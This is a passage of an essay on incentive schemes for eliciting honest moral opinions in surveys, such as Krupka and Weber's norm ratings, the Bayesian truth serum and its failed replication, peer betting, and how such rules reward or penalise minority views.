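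The actions came from the dictator game, a standard experiment in which one person, the dictator, decides how to divide money with a stranger who has no say. In the usual version, the dictator starts with $10 and the stranger with nothing. In a "bully" version, both start with $5, and the dictator can give or take any whole number of dollars up to five. Both versions allow the same 11 final divisions. The table shows some of the average ratings, on a scale from −1 (everyone rated the action very inappropriate) to +1 (everyone rated it very appropriate).

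| Dictator's and stranger's final amounts | Usual version | Bully version |
|---|---|---|
| $10 and $0 | −0.80 (gives nothing) | −0.90 (takes $5) |
| $8 and $2 | −0.44 (gives $2) | −0.67 (takes $3) |
| $6 and $4 | +0.14 (gives $4) | −0.09 (takes $1) |
| $5 and $5 | +0.87 (gives $5) | +0.93 (takes nothing) |
| $0 and $10 | +0.18 (gives $10) | +0.04 (gives $5) |

Taking money got worse ratings than failing to give it, even when both people ended up with the same amounts. Other participants, who knew nothing about the ratings, then played the game for real money. The ratings helped predict how their choices would differ between the two versions. Krupka and Weber estimate that people will give up roughly $5 to act appropriately rather than inappropriately. The ratings therefore seem to reflect something that guides behaviour, and not just to be the product of a guessing game.

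Ratings were split on a dictator who gives everything away. In the usual version, 43% of people rated this very appropriate and 26% very inappropriate. In the bully version, the figures were 38% and 36%. These people were trying to agree, so the split suggests that they didn't know what most people would say. If they had been giving their own opinions for a flat fee, we would conclude from the same split that they disagreed about extreme generosity.

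It is harder to tell how far the ratings differ from the raters' own opinions. Krupka and Weber collected only paid ratings, and a proper comparison would need a second group that gives personal opinions without being rewarded for matching. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) provide some indirect evidence. They collected ratings separately from dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the game, and found them stable across the three roles. Dictators might be expected to take a kinder view of keeping the money, so the stability suggests that all three groups were reporting a shared norm, but it could also mean that their personal opinions about sharing were similar.

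A person's opinion about eating meat can easily differ from the norm. A student who feels uneasy about meat, but knows that nearly everyone around her accepts it, would have the best chance of being paid under this method if she rated eating a steak as very appropriate. That answer suits Krupka and Weber's purpose, because they asked for the norm. But it would mislead a researcher who used the same payment to find out what students themselves think.

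### A smiling face as a rival to the norm

People who want to match others' answers can use any cue that stands out, not just the norm. Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2020), in *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms*, tested whether an irrelevant cue could replace the norm. They attached a face to each of the four ratings, from a red frown to a green smile, and made the happiest face bigger than the rest.

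Pilot studies first tested whether the cue worked without any moral question. In one, 84% of people said the enlarged face stood out the most. In another, people could earn $2 by choosing the same face as most other participants, and 88% chose the enlarged one. Even when all four faces were the same size, 78% chose the happiest, apparently in part because it reminded them of winning the money.

In the main experiment, 773 people rated the actions of a dictator dividing $10 and could earn money by matching the most common rating. Some saw no faces, some saw four faces of equal size, and some saw the enlarged smile. The faces had no detectable effect on ratings of giving half or less, where the norm is clear. They had a small effect on ratings of giving more than half, where people disagree and where a significantly larger share of participants seemed to follow the smile. The published version,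 *The coordinating power of social norms* (2021), covers two series of experiments with more than 3,000 subjects and also reports that the method is robust, especially where people have clear expectations about what is appropriate.

A cue that nearly nine in ten people follow when they have nothing else to go on had no visible effect when they knew the norm. People paid to match each other's answers about eating meat would therefore probably settle on the conventional answer, however the organiser laid out the page.

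It also casts some doubt on the idea that people will answer sincerely when there is no convention to consult. If they were paid to match each other's answers about promises to the dead, some might look for another way to agree, such as choosing the first option listed. The effect of the faces was small, though, so most raters must have relied on something else when the norm was unclear, quite possibly their own opinion.

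### The truth serum on torture and responsibility

The Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than people forecast, is meant to bring out honest answers instead of conventional ones. Schoenegger, who recommends it to philosophers who run surveys, tried it on 402 people. They read seven short cases from published studies and said how far they agreed with a statement about each. A control group of 191 received a flat £0.75. The other 211 received the same fee, but they also forecast how other participants would answer and read that an algorithm would score their honesty, with a £1 bonus for the top third.

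Two of the cases require a moral judgment about what someone does. In one, a captured terrorist knows how to defuse a bomb that is expected to kill thousands, and the statement is that torturing him is morally permissible. In the other, a woman whose brain tumour leaves her unable to control her rage rams her neighbour's car and breaks his legs, and the statement is that she is responsible for the crash. The remaining cases are about knowledge, modesty, government messages that encourage people to pay taxes, truth, and free choice in a world where earlier events determine everything.

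The two groups' answers differed significantly on four of the seven cases, but not on torture or responsibility. In the control group, 68% agreed at least slightly that the torture was permissible, compared with 70% in the truth-serum group. More of the control group held the woman responsible (34% versus 29%), but that gap could easily arise by chance.

The four differences are less solid than they look. Schoenegger's main test treats the control group's percentages as exactly what people say without the truth serum, but they are estimates from 191 people. This can matter a lot, as in the case about taxes, where only one person in the control group strongly agreed that the government's message restricts people's freedom of choice, compared with six in the other group. Those six answers account for about three quarters of the test statistic that made this difference significant. Schoenegger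 also reports a stricter test that allows for chance in both groups, which found differences on only the two cases about knowledge and truth. A third kind of test found none.

Schoenegger then repeated the experiment with a psychologist. Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022), in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, recruited 706 new participants for a registered report, a format in which reviewers approve the plan before the researchers collect any data. They divided people into four groups:

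- a control group on a flat fee;
- a group that could earn a £1 bonus for the "quality" of their answers, with no mention of honesty;
- a group that forecast other people's answers alongside their own, with no bonus;
- a group that received the full truth-serum treatment.

The control group also made forecasts, but only after answering all the questions, so that everyone spent about the same time for their fee.

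The table compares the truth-serum groups with the control groups. Each figure is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect. The replication's p-values are calculated from the test statistics that Schoenegger and Verheyen report.

| Case | Original, main test | Original, stricter test | Replication, main test |
|---|---|---|---|
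| Knowledge | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.35 |
| Modesty | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.007 |
| Message to taxpayers | under 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Torture | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Truth | under 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.12 |
| Responsibility | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Free choice | under 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

Schoenegger and Verheyen had set a strict threshold of 0.007 because they were running seven tests, and no case met it. Modesty just missed, with a p-value of 0.007006. Even at the usual threshold of 0.05, only modesty would have counted, and it wasn't among the four cases that had shifted the first time. This failure to replicate is more convincing because they used the same lenient main test as before.

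The study was designed to detect a conventionally small effect, so the treatment may still have a smaller one. The paper therefore leaves open whether researchers should use the truth serum.

The truth serum makes people think about what others believe, and that alone might pull their own answers towards the majority. But the group that made forecasts without a bonus differed from the control group only on the case about truth, and the stricter tests found no differences between any of the four groups. So there is little sign here that forecasting other people's moral views changes one's own.

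### Opinions that people might prefer to hide

The truth serum may have had little dishonesty to correct in these studies, because anonymous online participants have no obvious reason to hide their opinions about a ticking bomb. In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) therefore chose opinions that people might be embarrassed to admit. They asked 877 people from six English-speaking countries how much they agreed with ten statements, including "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups" and "Doctors spend too much time treating sickly older people".

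One group received a flat fee. Two other groups, the truth-serum groups, read that an algorithm would score their truthfulness, and participants could earn up to £1 extra if their scores were in the top half. Neville and Williams paid one of these groups any bonus for the first part of the survey before the second part began, hoping to make the promise more believable. They expected both truth-serum groups to admit to more prejudice than the flat-fee group.

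Instead, the truth-serum groups agreed less with the embarrassing views than the flat-fee group did, averaging 23.1 and 22.9 compared with 25.0 on a scale from 10 to 50. The difference is modest, about a third of a standard deviation, but much too large to be explained by chance. Paying some of the bonuses early had no noticeable effect.

Neville and Williams offer two explanations. Participants may have wanted to look good to researchers who had just said they would scrutinise the answers. Or some of the statements may not have been embarrassing. The participants were mostly young and well educated, and such people may agree by reflex that younger workers are more productive. If so, those who rejected the statement might have thought about it more.

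There is little evidence that participants thought harder, as the second explanation implies. Only one of the two truth-serum groups spent significantly longer on the survey than the flat-fee group, and only in the first part. If the second explanation were right, promising to reward honesty would help researchers collect considered judgments, because it would make people question what they would otherwise repeat.

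The results for individual statements are also inconclusive. Answers to four of the ten statements shifted significantly. People in the truth-serum groups gave less prejudiced answers about older patients, older workers and men's chances in the job market, but their answers on whether men face discrimination moved in the direction Neville and Williams had predicted. Answers to the four statements about equality between groups, the most plainly moral of the ten, did not shift significantly when tested one at a time.

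### Testing an instruction instead of a formula

Participants in all three of these studies were told that honesty would pay, but they weren't shown the formula. They read about an algorithm for detecting truth-telling, and in the two later studies they also read that it came from researchers at MIT and the journal *Science*. They couldn't work out which answer would score best. If Schoenegger had secretly handed out the bonuses by lottery, his participants would have had no reason to answer differently. He acknowledges that he tested the effect of the instructions, not of the truth serum itself.

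Lehmann calls this the intimidation method. He points out that the promise may also be false, since honesty maximises a person's expected payment only if the others are honest too and the theory's assumptions hold. If researchers use the method too often, participants may discover that the promise can be false and stop trusting them.

Lehmann nevertheless concludes that the method works, and that researchers have tested it much better than any of the payment rules. His evidence comes largely from questions where researchers could check people's answers against facts or behaviour. In the donation experiment mentioned earlier, one group promised 77% of their earnings when the choice was hypothetical, while another gave only 44% when the money was real. A third group, who faced the hypothetical choice after reading that honesty would pay, promised 47%.

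He also describes an experiment by Barrage and Lee, in which students voted on whether to donate to a public good. When the donation was real, 40% voted for it, compared with 81% when it was hypothetical. The promise to reward honesty lowered the hypothetical figure to 66%, but it affected only women and people with little experience of experiments. Telling students that people tend to overstate their generosity worked just as well.

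Researchers can compare hypothetical donations with real ones to see which answers are inflated, but they have no comparable check for opinions about torture. If the instruction had raised agreement with torture from 68% to 80%, we couldn't tell whether people had become more honest or had guessed at what the algorithm was looking for. Neville and Williams faced this problem. They had assumed that more prejudiced answers were more honest, and when people's answers became less prejudiced instead, the researchers had no independent way to check that assumption.

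Lehmann finished his review in May 2025, two months before the journal published Neville and Williams's study, so his favourable view of the instruction doesn't take their result into account.

In one experiment, Weaver and Prelec tested the truth-serum formula without telling people that honesty would pay. They asked a small group whether they recognised various names, some of them made up, and showed them their scores after each question. As the survey went on, these people claimed to recognise fewer of the made-up names, apparently because seeing their scores taught them to be more careful.

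People who get this kind of feedback learn to give whichever answers pay, and for made-up names those happened to be the honest ones. In the earlier example, where 20% of people think eating meat is wrong but others expected a higher share, each dissenter scored −0.51 for saying so. A dissenter who saw a negative score on each of a series of such topics might learn to give the majority's answer instead.

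### When players can see what pays

In 2014, the computer scientist Alice Gao and her colleagues tested how people respond to peer prediction when they can see the payments. As Lehmann describes the experiment, people recruited online played a simple game over many rounds. In each round, a player received one of two signals and reported one of two answers. The researchers didn't explain the mathematics or purpose of peer prediction, but showed players what they would earn in each of the four possible outcomes.

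In the experiment mentioned earlier, players soon coordinated on false reports that paid better, while a comparison group on fixed pay was more truthful.

It is hard to know how much of this would carry over to moral questions. The players had no personal attachment to their signals, so misreporting one didn't go against their convictions. Someone who thinks torture is monstrous may refuse to call it permissible for a few pence, even after 20 rounds in which everyone else has done so. But the players also had to discover which report to coordinate on. People who answer questions about eating meat already know which answer is the obvious one to coordinate on, so they might need fewer rounds to reach it.

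### Betting on everyone else's answer

Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, set out to design a payment that people can understand and that still rewards honesty. It works for yes-or-no questions:

1. The organiser announces what share of people is expected to answer yes, for example because 44% of an earlier group did.
2. Each person answers yes or no.
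3. If the share of yes answers turns out to be higher than announced, those who said yes gain the difference and those who said no lose it. If the share is lower, the gains and losses are reversed.

Suppose the stakes are £1 and 50% of people say yes. Everyone who said yes gains 6p, and everyone who said no loses 6p. As with the truth serum, a person whose honest answer is yes should take her own answer as a sign that yes is more common than she had thought, so she expects to gain by saying yes even if she is in the minority. If everyone gives the same answer, the organiser cancels all the bets, so people can't profit by all agreeing on an answer in advance.

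The first of their two experiments tested whether the bet makes people work for information. American students guessed which of two virtual boxes of coloured balls the researchers had selected. They could see a ball drawn from that box before guessing, but only if they first counted the zeros in a grid of digits. Compared with a flat fee, which gave students no financial reason to count, peer betting raised the share of tasks on which they counted by 14 to 16 percentage points. Paying for correct guesses raised it by 23 points, so the bet achieved almost two thirds of that effect even though its payment didn't depend on the right answer.

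In the second experiment, conducted in Britain in October and November 2020, 642 students said whether they had recently been in situations that went against official Covid-19 guidance, such as sharing a lift or attending a gathering with more than six people from outside their household. In the first week, students who had to bet were about 10 percentage points more likely to admit to such a situation than those paid a flat fee. In the second week, they were 8 or 9 points more likely. The answers of a third group, who saw the previous week's figures but didn't bet on them, didn't differ significantly from those of the flat-fee group.

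This is better evidence about incentives than the truth-serum studies, because these students knew how their answers would affect their pay. It still leaves some doubt about whether the extra admissions were true. The first week's bets used figures from an earlier survey that paid a flat fee, and people may have hidden some of their lapses in it. A student who suspected this could expect the share of admissions to rise once pay depended on the answers, so she could expect to earn more by admitting to a lapse she hadn't committed. The effect remained about as large in the second week, when the figures came from students who had themselves been betting, which weakens this explanation.

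The increase also seems to have occurred only when the researchers asked students whether something had happened at least once. The groups looked much the same when asked whether it had happened at least twice.

These questions were about what had happened in the past week. The researchers chose situations that depended partly on other people's behaviour, so that admitting to them would be only mildly embarrassing. The bet would be less reliable on a moral question such as whether eating meat is wrong. If an organiser asked that question and announced Pew's figure of 4%, the theory would require everyone to regard 4% as the best guess before consulting her own opinion. A vegetarian in ranching country who expects the figure to be 2% among her peers would do better by saying that eating meat is fine, and a committed meat-eater who has read that vegetarianism is spreading would do better by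 saying that eating meat is wrong.

### How strong is the evidence?

Lehmann advises against applying the rules he reviewed to science, policy or business for now, mainly because of their complexity. An incentive can't influence someone who doesn't understand how her answer affects her pay, and most of the rules are too complicated to explain to respondents. Their complexity also makes them hard to test, so researchers have often tested the promise of a reward for honesty instead. He recommends simpler rules and larger experiments. He finds the early results promising for a few methods, including reciprocal scoring, which pays groups of forecasters for coming close to another group's forecast.

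A simple payment rule carries its own risk on moral questions. Krupka and Weber's rule is very simple, and their method depends on people understanding that they should set their own opinion aside. In the experiments described here, people who answered a moral question knowing exactly what would pay were always paid for naming the norm. In the experiments meant to reward honest moral opinions, participants did not see the payment formula.

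A more informative experiment would give people the same moral questions under a flat fee, under a promise that honesty pays, and under a truth serum that shows them their scores after every answer. It would run for enough rounds to let them learn which answers pay. To find out whether the answers had moved towards convention, the researchers would also need a separate group to rate the same acts using Krupka and Weber's method. To test for a move towards considered judgment, they would need to know what similar people say after studying the arguments, as students did in Schwitzgebel and his colleagues' work on eating meat.

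## When a minority moral view loses money and when it gains

In the earlier example where 20% of people think eating meat is wrong, the dissenters gained or lost points under the truth serum depending on what everyone else had forecast. Whether real dissenters would gain therefore depends on whether people tend to underestimate or overestimate how many others hold an unpopular view. As far as the published experiments show, no one has scored such views with the truth serum on a large scale, but several surveys have collected both people's opinions and their guesses about how many others share them.

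### Three penalties

A dissenter can fare badly in three ways:

- **Lower pay:** she reports her view honestly and earns less than people who give the majority answer.
- **Unpaid reflection:** she earns nothing extra for the thinking that led her to dissent.
- **A lost view:** the organiser's summary of the answers leaves her view out.

A minority view can be left out of the result without its holders losing money. For example, if an organiser pays everyone a flat fee and announces only the majority answer, dissenters earn as much as anyone else.

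Under the peer truth serum of Faltings and colleagues, dissenters can earn as much on average as the majority, even though most of them get nothing. Like output agreement, the rule pays only for a match, but it divides the payment by the share of people who have given that answer so far, which the organiser publishes. If the published share of dissent is 10%, a match on dissent pays 10 units and a match on the majority answer pays 1.11. When the published shares are accurate, each answer earns one unit on average, but nine out of ten dissenters get nothing. Someone whose view nobody else shares always gets nothing.

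Rare views also make this rule expensive. If the organiser can't pay anyone more than $10, the average payment is $1 when 10% dissent and 1 cent when 0.1% do.

The peer truth serum doesn't reward people for repeating the published shares, because someone who knows nothing else expects the same payment whichever answer she gives. The organiser can subtract that amount from every payment, so that person expects to earn zero. But someone who reflects for a week also expects to earn zero, unless her reflection changes her estimate of what other people will say.

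Whether a view gets lost depends on how the organiser combines the answers. Prelec and colleagues simulated ideal Bayesian voters on randomly generated yes-or-no questions. Individual voters were right 75% of the time, and a majority vote discarded the correct answer on 14% of questions. The surprisingly popular rule was almost always right when the simulated crowd was large.

| Method | Lower pay for honest dissent? | Unpaid reflection? | Dissent lost from the result? |
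|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee and majority vote | No | Yes | Yes |
| Output agreement | Yes | Yes, if convention predicts peers better | Yes, if dissenters conform to get paid |
| Scored forecasts (Miller and colleagues) | Yes on average, but lying would pay even less | Yes, if convention predicts peers better | Not if the organiser publishes all the answers |
| Bayesian truth serum | Only if people overestimate dissent | Yes for the group as a whole, if its two scores have equal weight | Not if the organiser publishes all the answers |
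| Peer truth serum | Not on average, if the published shares are accurate | Yes, unless it helps to predict peers | Not if the organiser publishes all the answers |
| Flat fee and surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes | Only if people overestimate dissent |

### Views that people underestimate

The truth serum pays most for views that are more common than people think. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately reject a norm but wrongly assume that most of the others accept it. *Pluralistic Ignorance and Bayesian Truth Serum* (The Noisy Channel, 2010) describes how its author had hoped to improve online reviews with markets in which people bet on the group's opinion, then realised that pluralistic ignorance could ruin such a market. People would do best to suppress their own opinion and bet on the one they wrongly attribute to everyone else.

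In Saudi Arabia, husbands commonly have the final word on whether their wives take a job. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, brought together 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men also guessed how many others in the room had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. The average guess was 63%.

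If we treat that average as the pooled forecast, supporting women's work scores ln (87 ÷ 63), or +0.32, under the truth serum, and opposing it scores ln (13 ÷ 37), or −1.05. (The truth serum uses the geometric mean, which is a little lower, so both scores would be somewhat higher.)

The supporters were a large majority, and the average man knew that they were a majority in the room. But when the researchers phoned three to five months later, men who had not seen the true figure guessed on average that 44% of their neighbours would agree that women should be allowed to work outside the home. If output agreement paid $2 for matching a neighbour, a supporter with that guess would expect to earn $0.88 for answering honestly and $1.12 for saying that women should not be allowed to.

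Some of the 87% might have been trying to sound modern. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 men across the country. Half gave their opinion directly, and 82% supported women's work. The other half said only how many statements on a list they agreed with, so nobody could tell which ones. Comparing their totals with those for the same list without the statement about women's work put support at 80%, so there is little sign that men exaggerated their support.

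The truth serum rewards a hidden view only if enough people reveal it. With support forecast at 63%, at least 72% of the Riyadh supporters would have to answer honestly for reported support to exceed the forecast. If only half did, support would score −0.37 and opposition +0.42. A commenter on The Noisy Channel pointed out that people can also settle on reporting a prejudice that they all know nobody believes.

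The reward also lasts only as long as people underestimate how many others share the view. In a later Saudi survey, men who very rarely discussed the topic with male friends and relatives underestimated support by an average of 40 percentage points, compared with 4 points for men who discussed it very often.

Knowing other people's answers can matter more than any bonus, though. The researchers told half of the Riyadh men how their group had answered, then offered all of the men a choice between a $5 gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the men who were told, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Over the following months, 16% of the informed men's wives applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men's wives.

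Whether a view looks underestimated may depend on the wording of the question. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, based on a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely replicates the original finding but reports markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family.

### Views that people overestimate

But people usually overestimate the size of small groups. According to an article in Daily Citizen, the news site of the advocacy group Focus on the Family, a YouGov poll found that Americans put the share of vegans and vegetarians at about a third, when the true figure is 5%. They also greatly overestimated how many people are left-handed. If respondents forecast that a third of people hold a view and only 5% do, the truth serum would score that view at about −1.9 and the majority answer at +0.35.

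Some vegetarians don't think eating meat is wrong and only want to lower their cholesterol. But if people misjudge how common the moral view is by as much as they misjudge how common vegetarianism is, the 4% in Pew's survey would score very badly.

Researchers disagree about why this happens. YouGov attributes it to uncertainty-based rescaling, in which people who are unsure of a figure shift their estimate towards what they would expect of groups in general. This raises estimates of small groups and lowers estimates of large ones. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, argue that perception also contributes, because people notice and remember whatever is rare. Their explanation may apply less to moral opinions, which aren't visible, though a few vocal campaigners could have the same effect.

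If rescaling applies to opinions too, it brings back the bias that the truth serum is supposed to remove. Prelec's theorem assumes that people forecast like ideal Bayesian reasoners. If they instead shrink every estimate towards the middle, large majorities will look surprisingly common and small minorities surprisingly rare, whatever the question. A dissenter who knows this can expect to earn more by conforming.

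Rescaling might explain part of the Saudi result, since 87% is a large share and 63% is closer to the middle. It probably can't explain all of it, because if most neighbours supported women's work too, shrinking the estimate towards 50% wouldn't have lowered the average guess to 44%. Americans' guesses about climate policy also seem too low for rescaling to explain fully. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* reports a shortfall of nearly half.

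If it runs for long enough, the peer truth serum corrects overestimates of a minority view's share better than the truth serum does. Suppose the organiser starts with a published share of 20% for a view that 5% hold. At first, a dissenter earns an average of 0.25 units and everyone else earns 1.19. As honest answers come in, the published share falls towards 5% and the difference disappears. The truth serum has no such correction unless people see the results and improve their forecasts.

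### Views with hardly any supporters

A person may also arrive at a moral view that almost nobody has considered. If the survey offers only "wrong" and "not wrong", she may be unable to express it.

Suppose people can write in their own answers, and one person in 1,000 writes that it is wrong to create artificial languages that nobody will speak. Output agreement and the peer truth serum both pay her nothing, because no one else's answer matches hers. Faltings and colleagues prove a more general result. If a rule collects only answers and must work whatever people initially believe, the part of the payment that depends on a person's own report must be zero when she and her peer disagree.

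The truth serum gives her an arbitrary score, so her pay depends on a technical setting that has nothing to do with languages. Nobody else forecasts her answer, and a forecast of zero would make her score infinite, so the organiser has to set a minimum forecast. Her answer's actual share is 0.1%. She scores zero if the minimum is also 0.1%, −2.3 if it is 1%, and +2.3 if it is 0.01%.

### Views that later won

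Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) shows how a minority moral view became the majority view. In 1958, 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and White people. Approval reached 20% in 1968, passed 50% in 1997 and was 94% in 2021.

Under output agreement with a $2 prize, someone who approved in 1958 would have earned 8 cents on average. We can't calculate her truth-serum score because these figures don't include people's guesses about each other's answers. She would have gained if the average guess for the share who approved was below 4%, and scored −0.92 if it was 10%. People tend to overestimate the size of small groups, which makes a loss more likely.

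She might have done very well ten years later. If everyone in 1968 had forecast the 1958 figure of 4%, when 20% actually approved, approval would have scored ln(20 ÷ 4), or +1.61. Under the peer truth serum, with the 1958 figure as the published share, people who approved would have averaged 5 units and everyone else 0.83. Both rules reward any view that is spreading faster than people realise, including a prejudice.

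Earnings also depended on which peers the organiser chose. In 1968, 17% of White adults approved, compared with 56% of non-White adults. A non-White American who approved would have earned more than one who disapproved if the organiser matched them with other non-White adults, and much less if it matched them with White adults. Similarly, opposition to slavery was presumably never a minority view among enslaved people, but few organisers of the time would have included them on the panel.

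A question about segregation could have produced the opposite result in the same year. Bursztyn and colleagues cite O'Gorman's finding that most White Americans in 1968 substantially overestimated how many other White people supported racial segregation. Opposition to segregation would therefore have been surprisingly common among White respondents, even if approval of interracial marriage was not.

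We can't tell whether some views would have gained or lost money, because people didn't dare to voice them. Around 1785, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay against punishing sex between men, which was then a capital crime in England. He never published it, and it first appeared in print in 1978. Gallup's *Record-High 70% in U.S. Support Same-Sex Marriage* (2021) reported that 70% of Americans supported legal same-sex marriage, which goes well beyond what Bentham proposed. We don't know whether he was nearly alone in 1785 or whether many of his contemporaries privately agreed. Even if many did, the truth serum would have rewarded him only if enough of them had answered honestly, and a small bonus would hardly have made up for the risk to their reputations.

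These views may have gained acceptance for reasons other than reflection. Many Americans have grown up regarding interracial marriage as normal since the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide in 1967. Many older people must also have changed their answer, because 91% of people aged 50 or over approved in 2021, and they had all been at least 20 in 1991, when no age group's approval was above 64%. They may have changed it because arguments persuaded them, because a relative had married someone of another race, or because disapproval had become embarrassing. Approval is now the conventional answer, and polls don't measure how many people would still give it after careful thought.

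### When agreement is evidence

These examples are also a biased sample, because histories of moral progress leave out the views that failed. For every abolitionist, there were presumably many people with an odd moral theory that nobody took up, and many of those theories deserved to fail. An organiser who wants correct answers may therefore be right to give the majority more weight.

The classic argument for deferring to the majority comes from the French mathematician Condorcet. Suppose a moral question has a correct answer, and each of 101 people has a 60% chance of finding it. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. A dissenter who thinks she is no better at ethics than anyone else should then take the disagreement as strong evidence that she has made a mistake.

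Both assumptions are easy to doubt in ethics. If each person has only a 40% chance of being right, perhaps because everyone profits from the practice in question, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. People also rarely form their moral views independently. Suppose the 101 people get their opinions from three preachers with roughly equal followings, and each preacher has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right only 65% of the time, so asking 101 people is no better than asking the three preachers.

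This makes agreement weaker evidence, but it doesn't make dissent more reliable. Agreement between people with different upbringings and interests should count for more, because they are less likely to share errors. If slaveholders and enslaved people both called a practice cruel, their agreement would be stronger evidence of cruelty than agreement among slaveholders alone.

Paying people simply for dissenting would be worse than paying them for agreeing. Suppose the organiser paid $2 to everyone whose answer differed from a random peer's. If people expected 4% to say that eating meat is wrong, they would all have a reason to say so themselves. Once they realised that everyone had the same reason, they would have a reason to switch back. The only stable expectation is an even split, which people could produce by tossing coins.

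### The homeopathy objection

The truth serum avoids this problem because it rewards only views more common than people forecast, but crank views can also meet that condition. After Stuart Armstrong explained the method on the forum LessWrong in *Why is the surprisingly popular answer correct?* (2017), a reader asked how it would handle the question "Does homeopathy cure cancer?" Believers in homeopathy know that most people disagree with them, while most people may not know how many believers there are.

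Suppose 5% of respondents believe that homeopathy cures cancer. The believers forecast that 5% will give that answer, and everyone else forecasts 1%. The geometric mean of the forecasts is about 1.1%, so the believers score +1.53 and the surprisingly popular rule selects their answer.

Armstrong replied that the view won't be surprisingly popular if most people know about the believers. If everyone else had forecast 8%, the believers would have scored −0.45. This is reassuring when a fringe is notorious, and people's tendency to overestimate small groups also helps. But the score still depends on how well known the believers are, so good publicity could lower a moral reformer's score in the same way.

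A researcher who helped develop the surprisingly popular method told Princeton Engineering that "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention". That makes sense for the people who knew that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania. But another LessWrong reader thought the method would work only for honest mistakes, such as those about state capitals, and not for tribalism. A believer in homeopathy can dismiss all disagreement as a conspiracy by drug companies, so expecting to be outnumbered doesn't make him check his answer. Moral and political groups often have similar explanations for why everyone else is wrong.

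Believers could also cheat by forecasting 0.01% for their own view to make it look more surprising. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by paying people according to the truth serum, which penalises inaccurate forecasts. That would help against such cheating, but the believers in this example accurately forecast how many people share their view.

The method also requires people's opinions to track the truth, and Armstrong doubts that they do on purely subjective questions. On a moral question such as whether killing is wrong, he thinks the method would in practice show what follows from "widely shared moral criteria". Some dissenters could still be right by those criteria. Most people already object to cruelty, so someone who has visited a factory farm may know something relevant by their standards, much like the person who knows about Harrisburg. But someone who thinks the shared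 standards are mistaken, for example because they give less weight to a pig's suffering than to a person's, can't expect the method to prove her right.

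## Rules meant to pay for reflection

Under the rules described so far, a person who thinks hard about a moral question often earns no more than someone who repeats the conventional answer, and may earn less. Several researchers have tried to design rules that reward the extra thought, but for other tasks, such as grading essays and forecasting deaths in a pandemic. Some of their assumptions are harder to accept for moral questions.

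### Paying for what the obvious answer leaves out

Most people who guess which US state is closest to Africa say Florida, but the correct answer is Maine. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) use this example in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* to show why experts withhold what they know. If the organiser pays people for matching a peer, an expert can expect to earn more by saying Florida too.

But the expert can also predict that most people will say Florida, while people who say Florida don't know that experts say Maine. Kong and Schoenebeck's key assumption is that, in general, people with more expertise, or who make more effort, know what people with less would say. Their rules therefore ask each person for her own answer and let her add the answers she expects from less careful people.

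The payment is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. If a friend accurately reports how a fair coin landed, her report carries ln 2, or 0.69 units, of information about the coin. If she reports at random, it carries none. Conditional mutual information measures how much her report tells someone who already knows a third thing. Kong and Schoenebeck rank the possible signals from easy to demanding and pay each person like this:

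payment = sum over levels of [weight × information her reports carry about a peer's answer at that level, given the peers' answers at all easier levels]

They illustrate this with students grading each other's essays. Quality and writing are both good in 40% of essays and both bad in another 40%. In the rest, one is good and the other bad. Half of the essays are long, whatever their quality. A student who checks the length is always right, one who checks the writing is right 90% of the time, and one who reads for quality is right 70% of the time. The table shows how much information each kind of check provides about a peer's reports.

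| What the student checked | Peer's report on length | Peer's report on writing, given length | Peer's report on quality, given length and writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.6931 | 0 | 0 | 0.6931 |
| Length and writing | 0.6931 | 0.2218 | 0.0041 | 0.9190 |
| Length, writing and quality | 0.6931 | 0.2259 | 0.0115 | 0.9305 |

If the organiser paid for the total, a student who never read for quality could still earn 99% of the maximum. But in the quality column, proper reading earns 2.8 times as much as checking the writing, so the organiser can reward proper reading by giving that column a large weight.

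The weight may have to be very large. In the example, two of the ten students are efficient readers, who need 5 units of effort to judge quality and 2 to judge writing. The cheapest way to get them to judge quality is to weight it about 760 times as heavily as writing. They then earn just enough to cover their effort. The other eight, who would need 10 units of effort, do best by skipping the task.

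#### Sorting acts by convention

In practice, the organiser has to estimate these amounts of information from people's answers. When people answer several questions, Kong and Schoenebeck adapt Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which adds a point when two people's answers to the same question match and deducts one when their answers to different questions match. The new version compares only questions that have the same low-effort answer. For example, it compares essays without typos only with other essays without typos.

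We apply this to the earlier list of moral questions, where the convention is right 80% of the time, reflective people are right 70% of the time, and conformers read the convention correctly 95% of the time. Suppose the organiser knows the convention and sorts the acts into two piles, those it permits and those it condemns. Of the permitted acts, 20% are wrong, and reflective people call 38% of them wrong. Two reflective people match 58% of the time on the same act and 52.9% of the time on different acts from this pile, so each earns 0.051 points on average. A conformer earns nothing on average, because her answers within a pile differ only when she misreads the convention.

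| Points per question, before the cost of thinking | Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule | Same rule, after sorting acts by convention |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reflects | 0.08 | 0.051 |
| One person conforms, the others reflect | 0.108 | 0 |
| Everyone conforms | 0.405 | 0 |
| One person reflects, the others conform | 0.108 | 0 |

Reflection is now an equilibrium if it costs less than 0.051 points. Universal conformity is still an equilibrium, since nobody gains by reflecting alone, but it no longer earns anyone points.

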